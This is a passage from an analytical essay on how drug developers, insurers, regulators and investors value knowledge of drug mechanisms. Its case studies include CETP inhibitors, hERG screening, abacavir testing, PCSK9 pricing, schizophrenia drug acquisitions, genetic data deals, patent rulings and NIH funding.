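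| Drug (year of main result) | HDL cholesterol | LDL or similar cholesterol | Heart attacks and similar events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib (2007) | +72% | −25% | 25% more |
| Dalcetrapib (2012) | About +35% | Little change | No clear difference |
| Evacetrapib (2017) | +133% | −31% | No clear difference |
| Anacetrapib (2017) | +104% | −18% | 9% fewer |

Dalcetrapib came closest to a pure test of raising HDL, and it did not help patients. Anacetrapib gave a small benefit over about four years in more than 30,000 patients, so *Hyperalphalipoproteinemia and Beyond* is too harsh in counting all three later drugs as failures. The benefit was roughly what the fall in harmful cholesterol alone would predict, and Merck decided not to apply for approval. Evacetrapib's result is harder to explain, though its trial lasted only about two years.

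The genetic evidence now supports the same conclusion. *Obicetrapib Impact on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (2025), a poster from the drug's developer, NewAmsterdam Pharma, attributes the protection that comes with low CETP activity to lower LDL, not higher HDL. The original studies correctly linked CETP to heart disease, but people drew the wrong conclusion about which of its effects mattered. The kind of genetic support that predicts success in drug pipelines can link a target to a disease without showing which of the target's effects matters.

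Obicetrapib is the newest drug that blocks CETP, and the company is selling it as a way to lower LDL. On 21 September 2026 the European Commission approved it, the first approval of such a drug anywhere. NewAmsterdam Pharma (2026) reports that it lowered LDL by up to 40% compared with placebo. LDL is again a surrogate endpoint, but a far better one, because several unrelated kinds of drug that lower it have prevented heart attacks.

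Regulators still want to know about the other routes. The European Commission's approval of obicetrapib requires NewAmsterdam Pharma to supply the final results of PREVAIL, a trial that counts heart attacks and deaths, according to secwatch.observer's *European Commission approves obicetrapib (Ubeslo/Evlarco) for hypercholesterolaemia; first approval worldwide* (2026), an automated summary of the company's stock-market filing. PREVAIL has about 10,000 patients, and MarketBeat's *NewAmsterdam Pharma Maps Obicetrapib Strategy as PREVAIL Interim Nears* gives early 2027 for a first look at the data. The company points to 21% fewer cardiovascular events in an earlier one-year trial, but that trial's main purpose was to measure LDL.

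### Cancer drugs that didn't need their targets

Torcetrapib acted on its stated target, but in 2019 a team at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory found a group of cancer drugs that killed cancer cells in ways unrelated to their stated targets.

The work began when Jason Sheltzer's laboratory was looking for genes that cancer cells need. It included MELK as a control because dozens of papers had reported that cancer cells die without it, but the cells grew perfectly well without MELK. In *The Serendipitous Off-Target Explorer*, an interview for the US National Cancer Institute, Sheltzer told Wang that for a long time his team thought they were doing the experiment wrong.

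Most of the earlier evidence came from RNA interference, which destroys the messages that cells use to make a protein. It rarely removes the protein completely, and it can accidentally affect other genes. Sheltzer's team used CRISPR, in which a short piece of RNA guides an enzyme to a matching stretch of DNA. The enzyme cuts the DNA, and the cell often scrambles the gene when it repairs the cut, so the cell and its descendants can't make a working protein from it.

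Lin, Giuliano and colleagues (2019), in *Off-target toxicity is a common mechanism of action of cancer drugs*, applied this to six supposed targets and ten drugs aimed at them. Seven of the drugs had already been in a total of 29 clinical trials, with planned enrolment of more than 1,000 patients. If a drug kills cancer cells by blocking a protein, deleting the gene for that protein should have two results:

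1. The cells should grow badly or die, since the deletion does the drug's job.
2. Any cells that survive should resist the drug, because it has nothing left to block.

Neither happened. The cells without the targets kept dividing, and every drug killed them as effectively as before.

The team then looked for the real target of one of the drugs, OTS964, whose developers said it blocked a protein called PBK. They exposed cancer cells to a very high concentration and waited for a few to become resistant. Cancer cells mutate constantly, and a chance mutation that changes the drug's real target can let a cell survive. The survivors had mutations in the gene for a different protein, CDK11. This evidence is convincing because it identifies a change that can protect a cell from the drug, whereas the deletions showed only that the drug didn't need PBK. Researchers had confirmed the target of the leukaemia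 drug imatinib in much the same way years earlier, so the stated mechanisms of cancer drugs are not all wrong.

The study doesn't show how many of them are. The team picked targets whose support came mainly from the older method, so the failure rate for cancer drugs in general is presumably much lower than ten out of ten. They also worked with cells in a dish, and Sheltzer told Wang that the experiments didn't test whether a target might matter in a patient for some other reason, such as helping a tumour grow a blood supply. A drug also usually leaves a little of its target's activity, while CRISPR can remove all of it, and cells may react differently to the two.

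Later work by the same laboratory suggests that a mistake about a drug's mechanism can keep developers from looking for the patients most likely to benefit. Developers had tested ralimetinib in patients as a drug that blocks a protein called p38α. According to *Inhibition of a lower potency target drives the anticancer activity*, the drug kills cancer cells by blocking EGFR, a well-known cancer target, even though it is over 30 times weaker against EGFR than against p38α. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that none of the patients responded to the drug. Drugs that block EGFR work best in patients whose tumours have particular mutations in the EGFR gene, and a company that believed ralimetinib worked by blocking p38α would have had no reason to look for those patients.

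Finding the right target didn't immediately lead to a good drug either. In *On-target toxicity limits the efficacy of CDK11 inhibition*, Julian, Crozier and colleagues (2025) designed a new drug to block CDK11 selectively, and bred mice that let them distinguish harm caused by blocking CDK11 from the drug's other harms. Blocking CDK11 itself caused widespread damage, so a dose strong enough to treat a tumour would probably be close to a dangerous one. A company would much rather learn this from mice than from a phase II trial.

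The target-deletion test costs much less than a clinical trial. Sheltzer mentions that the two lead researchers, Ann Lin and Chris Giuliano, were undergraduates when they did the work. He also told Wang that a drug that shrinks tumours and prolongs survival is "terrific" even when nobody is sure how it works. But he complained that doctors can't match drugs to patients without knowing how the drugs work. He was defending understanding as a means to better treatment, and he accepted the buyer's view that a drug should be judged by its results.

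### Terfenadine and the hERG channel

Mechanism has a better record in drug safety. Terfenadine was a popular hay fever drug that, unlike older ones, didn't make people sleepy. After its launch in the 1980s, doctors began to report that some patients taking it developed torsades de pointes, an abnormal heart rhythm that can kill. *Early afterdepolarisation tendency as a simulated pro-arrhythmic risk indicator* (McMillan, Gavaghan and Mirams, 2017) reports 41 cases linked to the drug before its withdrawal, one of them fatal.

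Almost everyone who took the drug was fine, which made the danger hard to find. *Beyond Body Weight* gives the explanation:

1. An enzyme called CYP3A4 normally turns nearly all of the terfenadine into another substance, fexofenadine, before it reaches the rest of the body.
2. Some other medicines, such as the antibiotic erythromycin, block the enzyme, and so does grapefruit juice. Terfenadine then builds up in the blood.
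3. At high concentrations it blocks the hERG channel, through which potassium leaves heart cells as they recover from each beat.
4. The cells recover too slowly, and the delay can set off torsades.

Fexofenadine relieves hay fever but doesn't have this effect on the heart. Terfenadine's manufacturer sold fexofenadine as Allegra, and its approval gave the FDA a good reason to act against terfenadine in 1997. Understanding the mechanism led to a safer product, and patients didn't need to know about potassium channels to buy it.

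At least three other drugs, for allergies, stomach trouble and infections, left the market for the same reason between 1997 and 2001, according to *25 Years of Cardiac Ion Channel QSAR*. They had little in common chemically or medically, but they all blocked hERG, so a company could now test any new compound for the problem. A laboratory adds the compound to cells engineered to carry the human channel and measures how much the electrical current falls.

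In 2005 this became part of two guidelines from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators agree on common requirements. S7B covers tests for hERG block in cells and for delayed recovery of the heart in animals. E14 covers tests in people for a longer QT interval, which is the time on a heart trace from the start of a beat's electrical signal to the end of recovery. Companies can run the cell test early, while they still have other compounds to choose from.

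*25 Years of Cardiac Ion Channel QSAR* reports that no new drugs were withdrawn for this reason from 2005 until at least 2021. At the earlier rate of about four every five years, there would have been about 13 withdrawals. The comparison is a little unfair because the earlier period was unusually bad and rare harms from newer drugs have had less time to appear. The painkiller propoxyphene left the US market in 2010 because of its effect on heart rhythm, but companies had been selling it for decades before the guidelines. Even so, screening very likely played a significant part in the improvement.

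Screening drugs for hERG block also produces false positives. Verapamil, an old heart drug, blocks hERG strongly but doesn't cause torsades, because it also blocks another channel and the two effects offset each other. A company that discovered it after 2005 might well have abandoned it. According to *Machine learning approach to evaluate TdP risk of drugs*, companies did drop drugs that posed no such risk. Nobody knows how many, since a company rarely finds out what an abandoned compound would have done.

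The remedy has been to understand the mechanism better. In 2013, after an FDA workshop, researchers launched the Comprehensive in vitro Proarrhythmia Assay (CiPA). They measure a drug's effect on several ion channels and put the results into a computer model of a heart cell to see whether the cell still recovers properly. In the model, verapamil's two effects can cancel out, as they do in patients. ICH has since revised its guidance on how to use S7B and E14, partly because of this work. A company with a drug like verapamil now has a way to argue that the drug is safe.

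### Abacavir and a test for one gene

Companies use the hERG test to identify compounds to avoid. Abacavir, an HIV drug, posed a different problem because it was good for most patients but dangerous for a few. Between 2% and 9% of patients, depending on the study, had an allergic reaction, typically in the first six weeks. They usually recovered when they stopped taking the drug, but taking it again could kill them.

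According to *Understanding the Economic Value of Molecular Diagnostic Tests*, the manufacturer noticed in its trial data that the risk differed by race and looked for a genetic cause. In 2002 researchers reported a strong link to HLA-B\*57:01, a version of a gene that helps the immune system tell the body's own cells from infected ones.

The PREDICT-1 trial tested whether knowing this helped. Researchers assigned 1,956 patients, most of them white, either to a genetic test before treatment, with carriers of HLA-B\*57:01 not getting abacavir, or to ordinary care. *Pharmacogenomics of antibacterial and antiviral therapies* gives the results:

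| | Tested first | Ordinary care |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions that doctors diagnosed | 3.4% | 7.8% |
| Reactions that a skin-patch test confirmed | 0% | 2.7% |

The numbers in the first row are higher because doctors diagnose reactions from symptoms such as fever and rash, which have many other causes. Testing about 23 patients prevented one diagnosed reaction, and testing 37 prevented one confirmed reaction. Just under half of the carriers who took the drug had a confirmed reaction, so roughly half of the carriers who avoid abacavir because of the test could have tolerated it. This matters less than it would for many drugs because patients with HIV have other treatments.

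US treatment guidelines included the test from 2008, and *The Importance of Patient-Specific Factors for Hepatic Drug Response and Toxicity* reports that the FDA and the EMA came to require it. The structural explanation came in 2012. Abacavir fits into a groove in the HLA-B\*57:01 protein and changes which fragments of the cell's own proteins it displays. Immune cells then treat these fragments as foreign and attack.

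Doctors adopted the test for abacavir reactions before anyone could fully explain them, because a reliable statistical link was enough to identify which patients would react. That link is still knowledge about differences between patients, the fourth kind listed earlier, and it made abacavir much easier to prescribe. Modafinil's manufacturer has no comparable way to predict who will get the drug's rare, dangerous rashes.

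### Predicting side effects from the target's genetics

Companies would like to predict a drug's side effects before giving it to anyone. *Phenotypes associated with genes encoding drug targets*, published in 2019, found that the kind of genetic evidence that helps predict whether a drug will work also helps predict its side effects in clinical trials. The paper recommends using this evidence to choose safer targets at the start, since a better compound won't help if the target itself is the problem.

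The 2025 study by Minikel and Nelson found a two-fold increase in risk, using the side effects listed on the labels of approved drugs. The genetic link was strongest for side effects that were severe, affected more people or were specific to a few drugs, which are the ones a company would most want to know about. The result held when the researchers excluded drugs for diseases that resembled the side effect. This matters because patients with heart disease, for example, will have heart problems whatever they take.

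But a doubled risk isn't much to act on. If a typical side effect had a 3% chance of appearing on a drug's label (an invented figure), genetic evidence would raise it to 6%. That could tell a company what to watch for in its trials, but would be a poor reason to abandon the drug. By contrast, the test for HLA-B\*57:01 identifies a group in which nearly half will react.

The genetics of a drug's target also can't show what the drug does through other molecules, as with terfenadine, but they can help show that an effect is off-target. Reecha Sofat and colleagues reported in 2010 that people with less active forms of CETP had cholesterol changes like those in people taking torcetrapib, but not higher blood pressure.

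### Which safety knowledge gets used

Companies and doctors adopted hERG screening and the abacavir test quickly and almost universally. Each was a fairly cheap test for one specific harm, and its result made clear what to do. Regulators then required the tests, or nearly did. A company that skipped them would also have taken a legal risk, as Merck's settlement over rofecoxib showed.

The other findings lack at least one of these features. Genetic evidence about a target suggests many possible harms but makes each only somewhat more likely. Deleting a drug's target is a cheap way to test whether the developer's explanation of how the drug works is right, and it gives a clear result, but a company can win approval without a correct explanation.

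Doctors may not use a test that predicts a specific harm unless it is required. Some people have too little of an enzyme that breaks down the chemotherapy drug fluorouracil, and an ordinary dose can kill them. A genetic test identifies many of them. The EMA recommended testing patients before treatment in 2020, and testing became routine in much of Europe. The FDA held back for years, and most American oncologists did not use the test. The biology was the same in both places, but the regulators' positions were probably not the only reason for the difference, since some American oncologists doubted that the test was accurate enough or worried about delaying treatment.

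These cases are few, and they all concern harms that someone had already identified. Identifying a harm can take research that nobody would commission as a safety test. Scientists learned what hERG does in the heart largely by studying families with an inherited heart rhythm disorder, and in 1995 they traced some of those cases to mutations in the hERG gene. Drug companies now screen every new compound against the hERG channel, relying on research that mostly began for another reason.

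## Prices, deals, patents and grants: who pays for mechanism knowledge

Drug companies got the science behind the hERG test almost for free, so the test's popularity is weak evidence of what they would have paid for that science. Prices and contracts are better evidence because they record what insurers, companies and governments paid.

### How a health service sets a ceiling on price

When deciding whether to cover a drug, insurers and health services often follow the advice of a health-technology assessor, an organization that estimates what a treatment is worth. England's is the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE).

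Assessors usually measure benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which, as NICE explains, combine the length of life a treatment adds with its effect on quality of life. A year in full health counts as one QALY and a year in poor health as a fraction of one. In 2026 the standard threshold rose to between £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY gained. If we leave out other costs and savings, the ceiling on price is simple:

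highest price = threshold × QALYs gained compared with current treatment

Suppose a one-off treatment improves a patient's health by 0.1 QALYs a year, and the trial that showed this lasted three years. Nobody knows whether the benefit will continue. NICE normally discounts future benefits by 3.5% a year, which gives these ceilings:

| How long the benefit lasts | QALYs gained, after discounting | Ceiling at £25,000 per QALY | Ceiling at £35,000 per QALY |
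|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years, the length of the trial | 0.28 | £7,000 | £9,800 |
| 10 years | 0.83 | £20,800 | £29,100 |
| 20 years | 1.42 | £35,500 | £49,700 |

The company could charge five times as much if NICE accepted the last row instead of the first, and the trial can't settle which is right. NICE's manual tells its committees to judge any projection beyond the trial partly by whether it is biologically plausible, and to compare scenarios in which the effect stops, fades or continues. A company that can explain why a repaired gene should stay repaired therefore has a much better case for the last row and the higher price.

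NICE doesn't give biology much weight when better evidence is available, though. For surrogate endpoints, its manual ranks biological plausibility lowest of three levels of evidence. Observational studies that link the surrogate to the outcome rank higher, and randomised trials in which treatment changed both rank highest. A company that wants to use this evidence from a drug with a different mechanism has to give a thorough justification.

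The manual also gives preference to patient subgroups defined by known, biologically plausible mechanisms, and warns against searching the data afterwards for a group that did well. If a drug gives 0.4 QALYs to a quarter of patients and nothing to the rest, the average gain is 0.1. A company that can identify those patients in advance could charge four times as much per patient, but for a quarter as many patients.

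In each of these cases, the mechanism matters because it changes NICE's estimate of the health gained. Two treatments with the same estimated gain and the same other costs have the same price ceiling, even if scientists fully understand one and not the other. NICE lists reasons to pay above the standard rate, such as severe disease, health inequalities and extreme rarity, but a well-understood mechanism isn't among them.

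So NICE pays for understanding only as an input. This is partly policy, since a public body that must get as much health as possible from a fixed budget could hardly pay extra for an explanation. We can't infer from it whether patients would pay extra with their own money.

### PCSK9 drugs: good genetics and reluctant insurers

The United States has no equivalent of NICE with general power over drug prices. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), an independent non-profit, publishes price benchmarks that insurers can use in negotiations. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, each benchmark is usually a range, from the price at which a drug costs $100,000 per QALY gained to the price at which it costs $150,000. ICER applied this method to two cholesterol drugs whose biology was about as well understood as that of any new drug.

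Receptors on liver cells remove LDL cholesterol from the blood, and a protein called PCSK9 causes the cells to destroy those receptors. In 2003 a French-led team found that some families with very high cholesterol had an overactive form of PCSK9. In 2006 Jonathan Cohen, Helen Hobbs and colleagues reported that, among Black participants in a long American study, those with a mutation that disabled one copy of the PCSK9 gene had 28% lower LDL and 88% less coronary heart disease than those without it. The 88% figure is uncertain because only one of the 85 carriers developed the disease, but it was still a striking reason to try blocking the protein.

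AJMC reports that in the summer of 2015 the FDA approved two antibodies that do this: alirocumab (Praluent), from Sanofi and Regeneron, and evolocumab (Repatha), from Amgen. Each cost more than $14,000 a year. The evidence at that point was mainly that they lowered LDL, a surrogate endpoint.

ICER (2015) put the evidence to an advisory panel that autumn. Most of the panel found it inadequate for patients who already had cardiovascular disease, mainly because they weren't sure that lowering LDL with these drugs would prevent heart attacks and strokes. The panel accepted the drugs for familial hypercholesterolaemia, an inherited form of high cholesterol, because those patients had a greater unmet need. After torcetrapib, it was reasonable to want more evidence than improved cholesterol levels and a genetic argument.

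To estimate the drugs' benefit, ICER assumed that they would reduce deaths, which no large trial had yet shown. On that assumption, its response to public comments (ICER, 2015) gives annual prices of $3,166, $5,404 and $7,735 at thresholds of $50,000, $100,000 and $150,000 per QALY. Even the highest was about half the list price.

Insurers responded by demanding prior authorization, which means a doctor must get the insurer's approval before it will pay. Navar, Taylor and colleagues (2017), in *Association of prior authorization and out-of-pocket costs*, followed 45,029 Americans who received a first prescription in the drugs' first year on sale. Insurers eventually approved 47.2% of them, and only 30.9% of the whole group ever got the drug. Among approved patients, 7.5% of those with nothing to pay failed to collect it, compared with more than 75% of those whose share was above $350.

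After adjustment for other factors, patients with higher LDL were no more likely to get insurance approval for PCSK9 inhibitors, which suggests that insurers weren't rationing the drugs on biological grounds. The American College of Cardiology's *Access to PCSK9 Inhibitors Explored in Database Analysis* (2017) reports that commercial insurers' rejection rates ranged from 33% to 78%, and that Navar thought this variation might reflect more than clinical judgement.

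### What the outcome trials did to the price

In 2017 Amgen published FOURIER, a trial of evolocumab in 27,564 patients with cardiovascular disease. Over about two years, 9.8% of patients on the drug had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 11.3% on placebo. The theory was right about at least the direction of the effect, but the drug did not significantly reduce cardiovascular deaths.

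In 2015, ICER based its price benchmark on beliefs about cholesterol, which it used to estimate results that nobody had measured. ICER (2017) replaced those assumptions with the trial's results, and the benchmark fell to between $1,725 and $2,242 a year, about 70% below the 2015 range. Although the trial succeeded, its results supported a lower price than the assumptions had.

Amgen objected that the new benchmark undervalued preventing heart attacks and strokes. An Amgen-sponsored study put the cost-effective price at $9,669, more than four times ICER's upper figure, BioPharma Dive reports. That gap is too large to treat these benchmarks as precise, even when they rest on a trial of more than 27,000 people.

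Two years may also have been too short to judge a drug whose genetic evidence came from people with lifelong low LDL. VESALIUS-CV, a later and longer trial, tested evolocumab in people at high risk who had not had a heart attack or stroke. Amgen (2026) reports that among 6,002 participants with high-risk diabetes, the drug reduced heart attacks, strokes and deaths from coronary disease by 29%. Deaths from any cause were 21% lower, but the company calls this result "nominal", so it is only suggestive. If it holds up, the 2015 assumption about deaths was partly right, though the shorter trial did not detect the effect.

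After FOURIER, Amgen also offered to refund insurers the cost of Repatha for any patient who went into hospital with a heart attack or stroke while taking it, provided the insurers eased their restrictions. Harvard Pilgrim, an insurer in New England, was the first to accept, according to BioPharma Dive. Such a contract shifts part of the risk to the manufacturer, which presumably knows more about its drug than the insurer does, so the insurer can accept it without having an opinion about PCSK9.

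Prices then came down. In 2018 a large trial found that alirocumab also prevented cardiovascular events. ICER set a benchmark for it of $2,300 to $3,400 a year for all patients like those in the trial, and $4,500 to $8,000 for those whose LDL had stayed high despite intensive statin treatment. Sanofi and Regeneron agreed to the higher range with Express Scripts, a company that manages drug coverage for insurers, in exchange for easier access to the drug, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *Amgen cuts Repatha price by 60 percent* (2018). In ICER's calculation, knowing which patients had most to gain was worth a couple of thousand dollars a year per patient.

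In October 2018, Amgen cut Repatha's list price by 60%, to $5,850 a year (Amgen, 2018). BioCentury's *Amgen drops Repatha list price by 60% to improve access for Medicare* (2018) reports that insurers were already getting that price through rebates, so the cut mattered most to patients whose out-of-pocket costs depended on the list price.

More patients then got the drugs. According to HCPLive (2024), the number whose insurer paid for a prescription in the first 90 days rose from 85,215 in 2015–2018 to 234,703 in 2019–2021, though insurers still rejected 31% of prescriptions over the whole period. Repatha's sales were $319 million in 2017 and, according to Amgen (2026), $3.0 billion in 2025. They reached $1.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, mainly because of higher volume.

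Better evidence and lower prices arrived at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much of this growth came from each. But knowledge of PCSK9 was not enough to make insurers pay $14,000 a year. Both the companies and the insurers had that knowledge in 2015, because academic scientists had published it. It was valuable to Amgen because it led to a drug worth billions of dollars a year.

### Two bets on the same receptors

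Large drug companies often buy small ones before a drug is approved, when a good explanation of how the drug works should matter more to the buyer than it does to insurers. In December 2023, two large companies made big deals within about two weeks, both based on the same idea about schizophrenia.

Older drugs for schizophrenia mostly block dopamine receptors. The new approach was to stimulate muscarinic receptors, which respond to another signalling chemical, acetylcholine. Of the five types, M1 and M4 seemed to matter most. The idea came partly from observing patients. In the 1990s Eli Lilly tested xanomeline, which activates these receptors, in people with Alzheimer's disease and noticed that it reduced their hallucinations and delusions. Lilly gave up on the drug because it caused so much nausea and vomiting.

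Karuna, a small Boston company, licensed xanomeline from Lilly in 2012 for $100,000 upfront, plus later payments if the drug succeeded. Karuna combined it with trospium, an old bladder drug that blocks muscarinic receptors but hardly enters the brain. Xanomeline could then act in the brain while trospium prevented many of the side effects elsewhere in the body. Coming up with this combination required knowing where the side effects came from, so it is a clear example of understanding as an input.

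| | Karuna | Cerevel |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer and announced price | Bristol Myers Squibb, about $14 billion | AbbVie, about $8.7 billion |
| Action of the schizophrenia drug | Activates M1 and M4 directly | Strengthens M4's response to acetylcholine |
| Evidence at the time of the deal | Three positive placebo-controlled trials | A promising early trial in 81 patients |
| What happened next | FDA approval in September 2024 | Failure in two phase II trials in November 2024 |

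Cerevel's more refined drug, emraclidine, acted on M4 alone, which was supposed to keep the benefit without the side effects or the need for a second drug. It failed in two trials. In one of them, symptom scores improved by 14.7 or 16.5 points, depending on the dose, compared with 13.5 on placebo. AbbVie later wrote off several billion dollars.

It isn't clear what went wrong. M1 may matter more than Cerevel thought, or the doses may have been wrong. Patients on placebo also improved a lot, which makes any drug's effect harder to see. Karuna's success had made the theory look stronger, so investors had good reason to find it encouraging for Cerevel. They applied evidence from one drug to another because the two shared a mechanism, as the FDA sometimes does, but this time the evidence misled them.

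The label for the approved drug, now called Cobenfy, is similar to modafinil's. It describes the mechanism in schizophrenia as unclear and states only that the benefit is thought to come from the drug's action on M1 and M4 receptors.

When Bristol Myers Squibb bought Karuna for $14 billion, it paid mostly for trial results and an application that the FDA was already reviewing, not for a complete explanation of how the drug worked. Karuna's share price is good evidence for this. The shares rose more than fivefold on the day in November 2019 when the company announced its first successful phase II trial. Investors already knew about muscarinic receptors, but they learned that day that the drug worked in patients. That result also made the theory more believable, so the value of the result and the value of the theory can't be entirely separated.

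AbbVie's purchase is the better example of paying for a theory, since the patient data were thin. But we can't tell from the deal how much AbbVie paid for the theory, because Cerevel had other drugs, including tavapadon for Parkinson's disease, which later succeeded in its phase III trials. Two deals are also a very small sample, and if emraclidine had worked, people would now be citing AbbVie as the company that understood the biology best.

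### What Amgen and GSK bought from the geneticists

In acquisitions like these, the buyer gets both a drug and knowledge of its mechanism. Some companies have bought knowledge about targets alone, which makes it easier to tell what they were paying for.

In 2012 Amgen paid $415 million for deCODE, an Icelandic company that combined DNA from a large part of the country's population with medical and family records. DeCODE had found many links between genes and diseases and published them in leading journals, but it went bankrupt in 2009 after failing to earn enough from drug development and genetic tests.

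Amgen bought deCODE mainly to help it choose targets and to find out early which existing programmes rested on weak ones, so it was buying understanding as an input. It did so more than a decade before anyone published the estimate that genetic support makes a programme 2.6 times as likely to succeed. At 2012 prices, avoiding a few failed phase III trials would have covered a good part of the cost, but Amgen has never published accounts that would show whether this happened.

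GSK made a similar bet in 2018, when it invested $300 million in 23andMe and became its exclusive partner for four years in finding drug targets. In 2022 GSK paid $50 million to extend the exclusivity for a fifth year. When that year ended, it took a one-year non-exclusive licence for $20 million.

The $300 million bought shares, so it isn't a price for data. The later payments are easier to compare because each covered roughly a year. GSK paid less than half as much once other companies could buy the same thing. The drop may have other causes. GSK may have already looked at the most promising genes, and 23andMe was short of money and in a poor position to bargain. But the drop is about what one would expect if much of the value of knowing a target comes from knowing it before competitors do.

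23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. It had sold most customers a single test, had suffered a large data breach, and had closed its own drug-development business a few months before. Regeneron first won the auction with a bid of $256 million. A non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, then beat it with $305 million. That is roughly $20 for each of 23andMe's about 15 million customers, much less than the price of a test kit.

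This was a low price for data that, by one estimate, nearly doubled the number of clinical-stage programmes with genetic support. Perhaps Regeneron doubted the estimate. The sale also raised legal worries about privacy, and customers could ask the company to delete their data. The biggest problem was probably that a drug company had good alternatives. Researchers can use UK Biobank, which has genetic and medical data on half a million volunteers, for a few thousand pounds, and Regeneron runs its own large sequencing centre.

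DeCODE and 23andMe both produced knowledge that helps other companies find drugs, and both went bankrupt. This suggests that selling such knowledge, even if it is valuable, is a bad business unless the seller also owns the drugs that come out of it.

### Why finding a mechanism doesn't earn a patent on the drugs

In principle, a patent could solve this problem. Finding mechanisms might be very profitable if whoever discovered that blocking a protein treats a disease could charge everyone who later blocked it. American courts have rejected patent claims like this in three important cases.

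US patent law requires an inventor to describe the invention well enough to show that they had it (written description) and to explain it well enough for others in the field to make and use it (enablement).

*University of Rochester v. G.D. Searle* (2004) arose from the discovery of the two cyclooxygenase enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Scientists at Rochester developed a test for whether a compound blocks COX-2 and spares COX-1. The university patented treating people with any compound that did this, and it sued the companies selling celecoxib on the day the patent was issued in 2000. A federal appeals court ruled the patent invalid for lack of written description. Rochester had explained what such a drug should do and how to recognize one, but it had not identified any compound that would do it.

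*Ariad v. Eli Lilly* (2010) concerned NF-κB, a protein that switches on many genes involved in inflammation. Researchers at Harvard, MIT and the Whitehead Institute discovered it and patented methods of reducing its activity in cells. Ariad, which held the licence, sued Lilly over two drugs that it said worked this way, and a jury awarded Ariad about $65 million.

Ariad's patent, unlike Rochester's, proposed some ways to block the protein. It named three kinds of molecule that might do it, but the court found the descriptions too sketchy to show that the inventors had any of them working. It threw out the award and wrote that "Patents are not awarded for academic theories, no matter how groundbreaking". The judges accepted that this rule might weaken the incentive to do research, but said Ariad had given no evidence that it slowed innovation.

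*Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023) went further, because Amgen had made a drug. Nobody disputed Amgen's patents on its own antibody against PCSK9. But it also claimed every antibody that attaches to certain spots on PCSK9 and stops it from binding the LDL receptor, and it used those broader claims to try to stop Sanofi and Regeneron from selling their own antibody.

Amgen's patents gave the structures of 26 antibodies and two methods for finding more. In *Amgen v. Sanofi*, the Supreme Court decided unanimously that this wasn't enough to support a claim that could cover millions of antibodies. The methods amounted to telling other scientists to make candidates and test them, which they would have done anyway. The Court ruled on enablement, whereas the earlier cases were decided on written description and involved patents without an adequately described compound. The ruling means that even a company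 with 26 working examples can't own all the other antibodies that work the same way unless its patent tells people how to make them.

There are strong arguments for these decisions. If Rochester had won, it could have demanded royalties on drugs that its scientists didn't know how to make, and other companies might have avoided COX-2 altogether. If Amgen had won, patients would have had only one PCSK9 antibody, and insurers would have had less bargaining power in 2018. But the decisions also mean that the discoverer of a mechanism usually can't charge the people who use it, so whoever pays for the discovery needs some other reason to do so.

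### What public money pays for

Taxpayers often pay for mechanism knowledge. The best-known estimate comes from a 2018 study by Ekaterina Cleary and colleagues at Bentley University. It examined how much of the research behind the 210 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2010 to 2016 had support from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States.

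They linked grants to drugs in three steps:

1. They searched PubMed, the standard index of medical papers, for the name of each drug and the name of its target.
2. They looked up which of those papers acknowledged an NIH grant, using the agency's own database.
3. They added up what the NIH had spent on those grants in the relevant years.

The search found more than two million papers, of which only about 131,000 were about the 210 drugs and nearly all the rest were about the drugs' 151 known targets. NIH grants supported 29% of the papers, at a cost of more than $100 billion between 2000 and 2016, about a fifth of the agency's budget. All 210 drugs had some NIH-funded research behind them.

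Most of this grant money paid for research on drug targets. For drugs from target-based discovery, 95% of the grant support appeared only in searches for the target, not the drug. For drugs from phenotypic discovery, the figure was 82%. So public research on the biology was extensive even for drugs whose discoverers hadn't started from a target, though much of it may have come too late to help them.

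A 2023 update by Cleary and colleagues in *JAMA Health Forum* covered 356 drugs approved from 2010 to 2019. It found that NIH funding, totaling $187 billion, contributed to 354 of them. On average, the NIH had spent about $1.3 billion on basic research for each drug target and about $52 million on applied research for each drug.

These totals don't measure the cost of discovering the drugs. A paper that mentions a target may concern a different disease or have taught drug developers nothing, and several drugs can share a target, so the same research supports all of them. The method shows that publicly funded scientists studied these targets a great deal, but not what would have happened without their work. The detailed histories are better evidence on that point, and they show that university laboratories contributed a great deal to the work on cereblon, the COX enzymes and PCSK9.

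### Why companies leave so much of it to others

Economists had an explanation for this pattern by the early 1960s. Richard Nelson argued in 1959 that a company will spend too little on basic research because it can't predict what the results will be useful for, and many of the uses will be in businesses it isn't in. Kenneth Arrow added in 1962 that information is hard to sell because buyers can't judge its value until they see it, and once they have seen it they no longer need to buy it.

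Suppose that working out a mechanism would cost $100 million and be worth $60 million to each of five drug companies. Together they would gain $300 million, so the research is worth doing. But if the result becomes public, a company that pays for it alone loses $40 million while its four rivals gain $60 million each. Each company would therefore do best to wait for another to pay.

Keeping the result secret, or charging for it, would give the discoverer a reason to pay for the research. But Arrow argued that letting another company use a known mechanism costs nothing, so it is wasteful to keep any company out with a fee or a secret. He concluded that governments or other non-profit funders would have to pay for much of this research and make the results free.

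Companies pay for understanding when they can get around the problem. UCB looked for levetiracetam's target because it owned the drug and wanted a successor. Amgen bought deCODE, so it could look at new results before publishing them. In 2018 Regeneron and five other companies agreed to fund the sequencing of UK Biobank volunteers' genes, with each of the five contributing $10 million. They could use the data for a limited time before other researchers got access. That deal resembles the made-up example, with the companies sharing the cost in return for early access.

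The theory is easy to overstate. Some companies fund basic research without such protection, partly because people who do research are better at understanding other people's. We also can't tell from the theory how large the shortfall is. Public funding may explain part of the companies' behaviour, since they have no reason to pay for research that the NIH will probably fund anyway.

Amgen's and GSK's payments show that companies value knowledge of mechanisms as an input to drug development. They would probably pay more if they could keep rivals from sharing the benefit, so low private spending is weak evidence that they don't value it. The much larger sums in the Karuna deal and in Repatha's sales followed evidence that the drugs worked.

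Buyers who paid for understanding as a feature are harder to find. Cobenfy may come closest, because Bristol Myers Squibb promoted it as the first new kind of schizophrenia drug in decades and priced it at about $22,500 a year, far more than generic antipsychotics. But it also seems to cause less weight gain and fewer movement problems than many of them, which would be reason enough to pay more. Its sales were only about $105 million in the first nine months of 2025, so the new mechanism doesn't seem to have created much demand on its own.

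## What AI buyers, investors and regulators pay for

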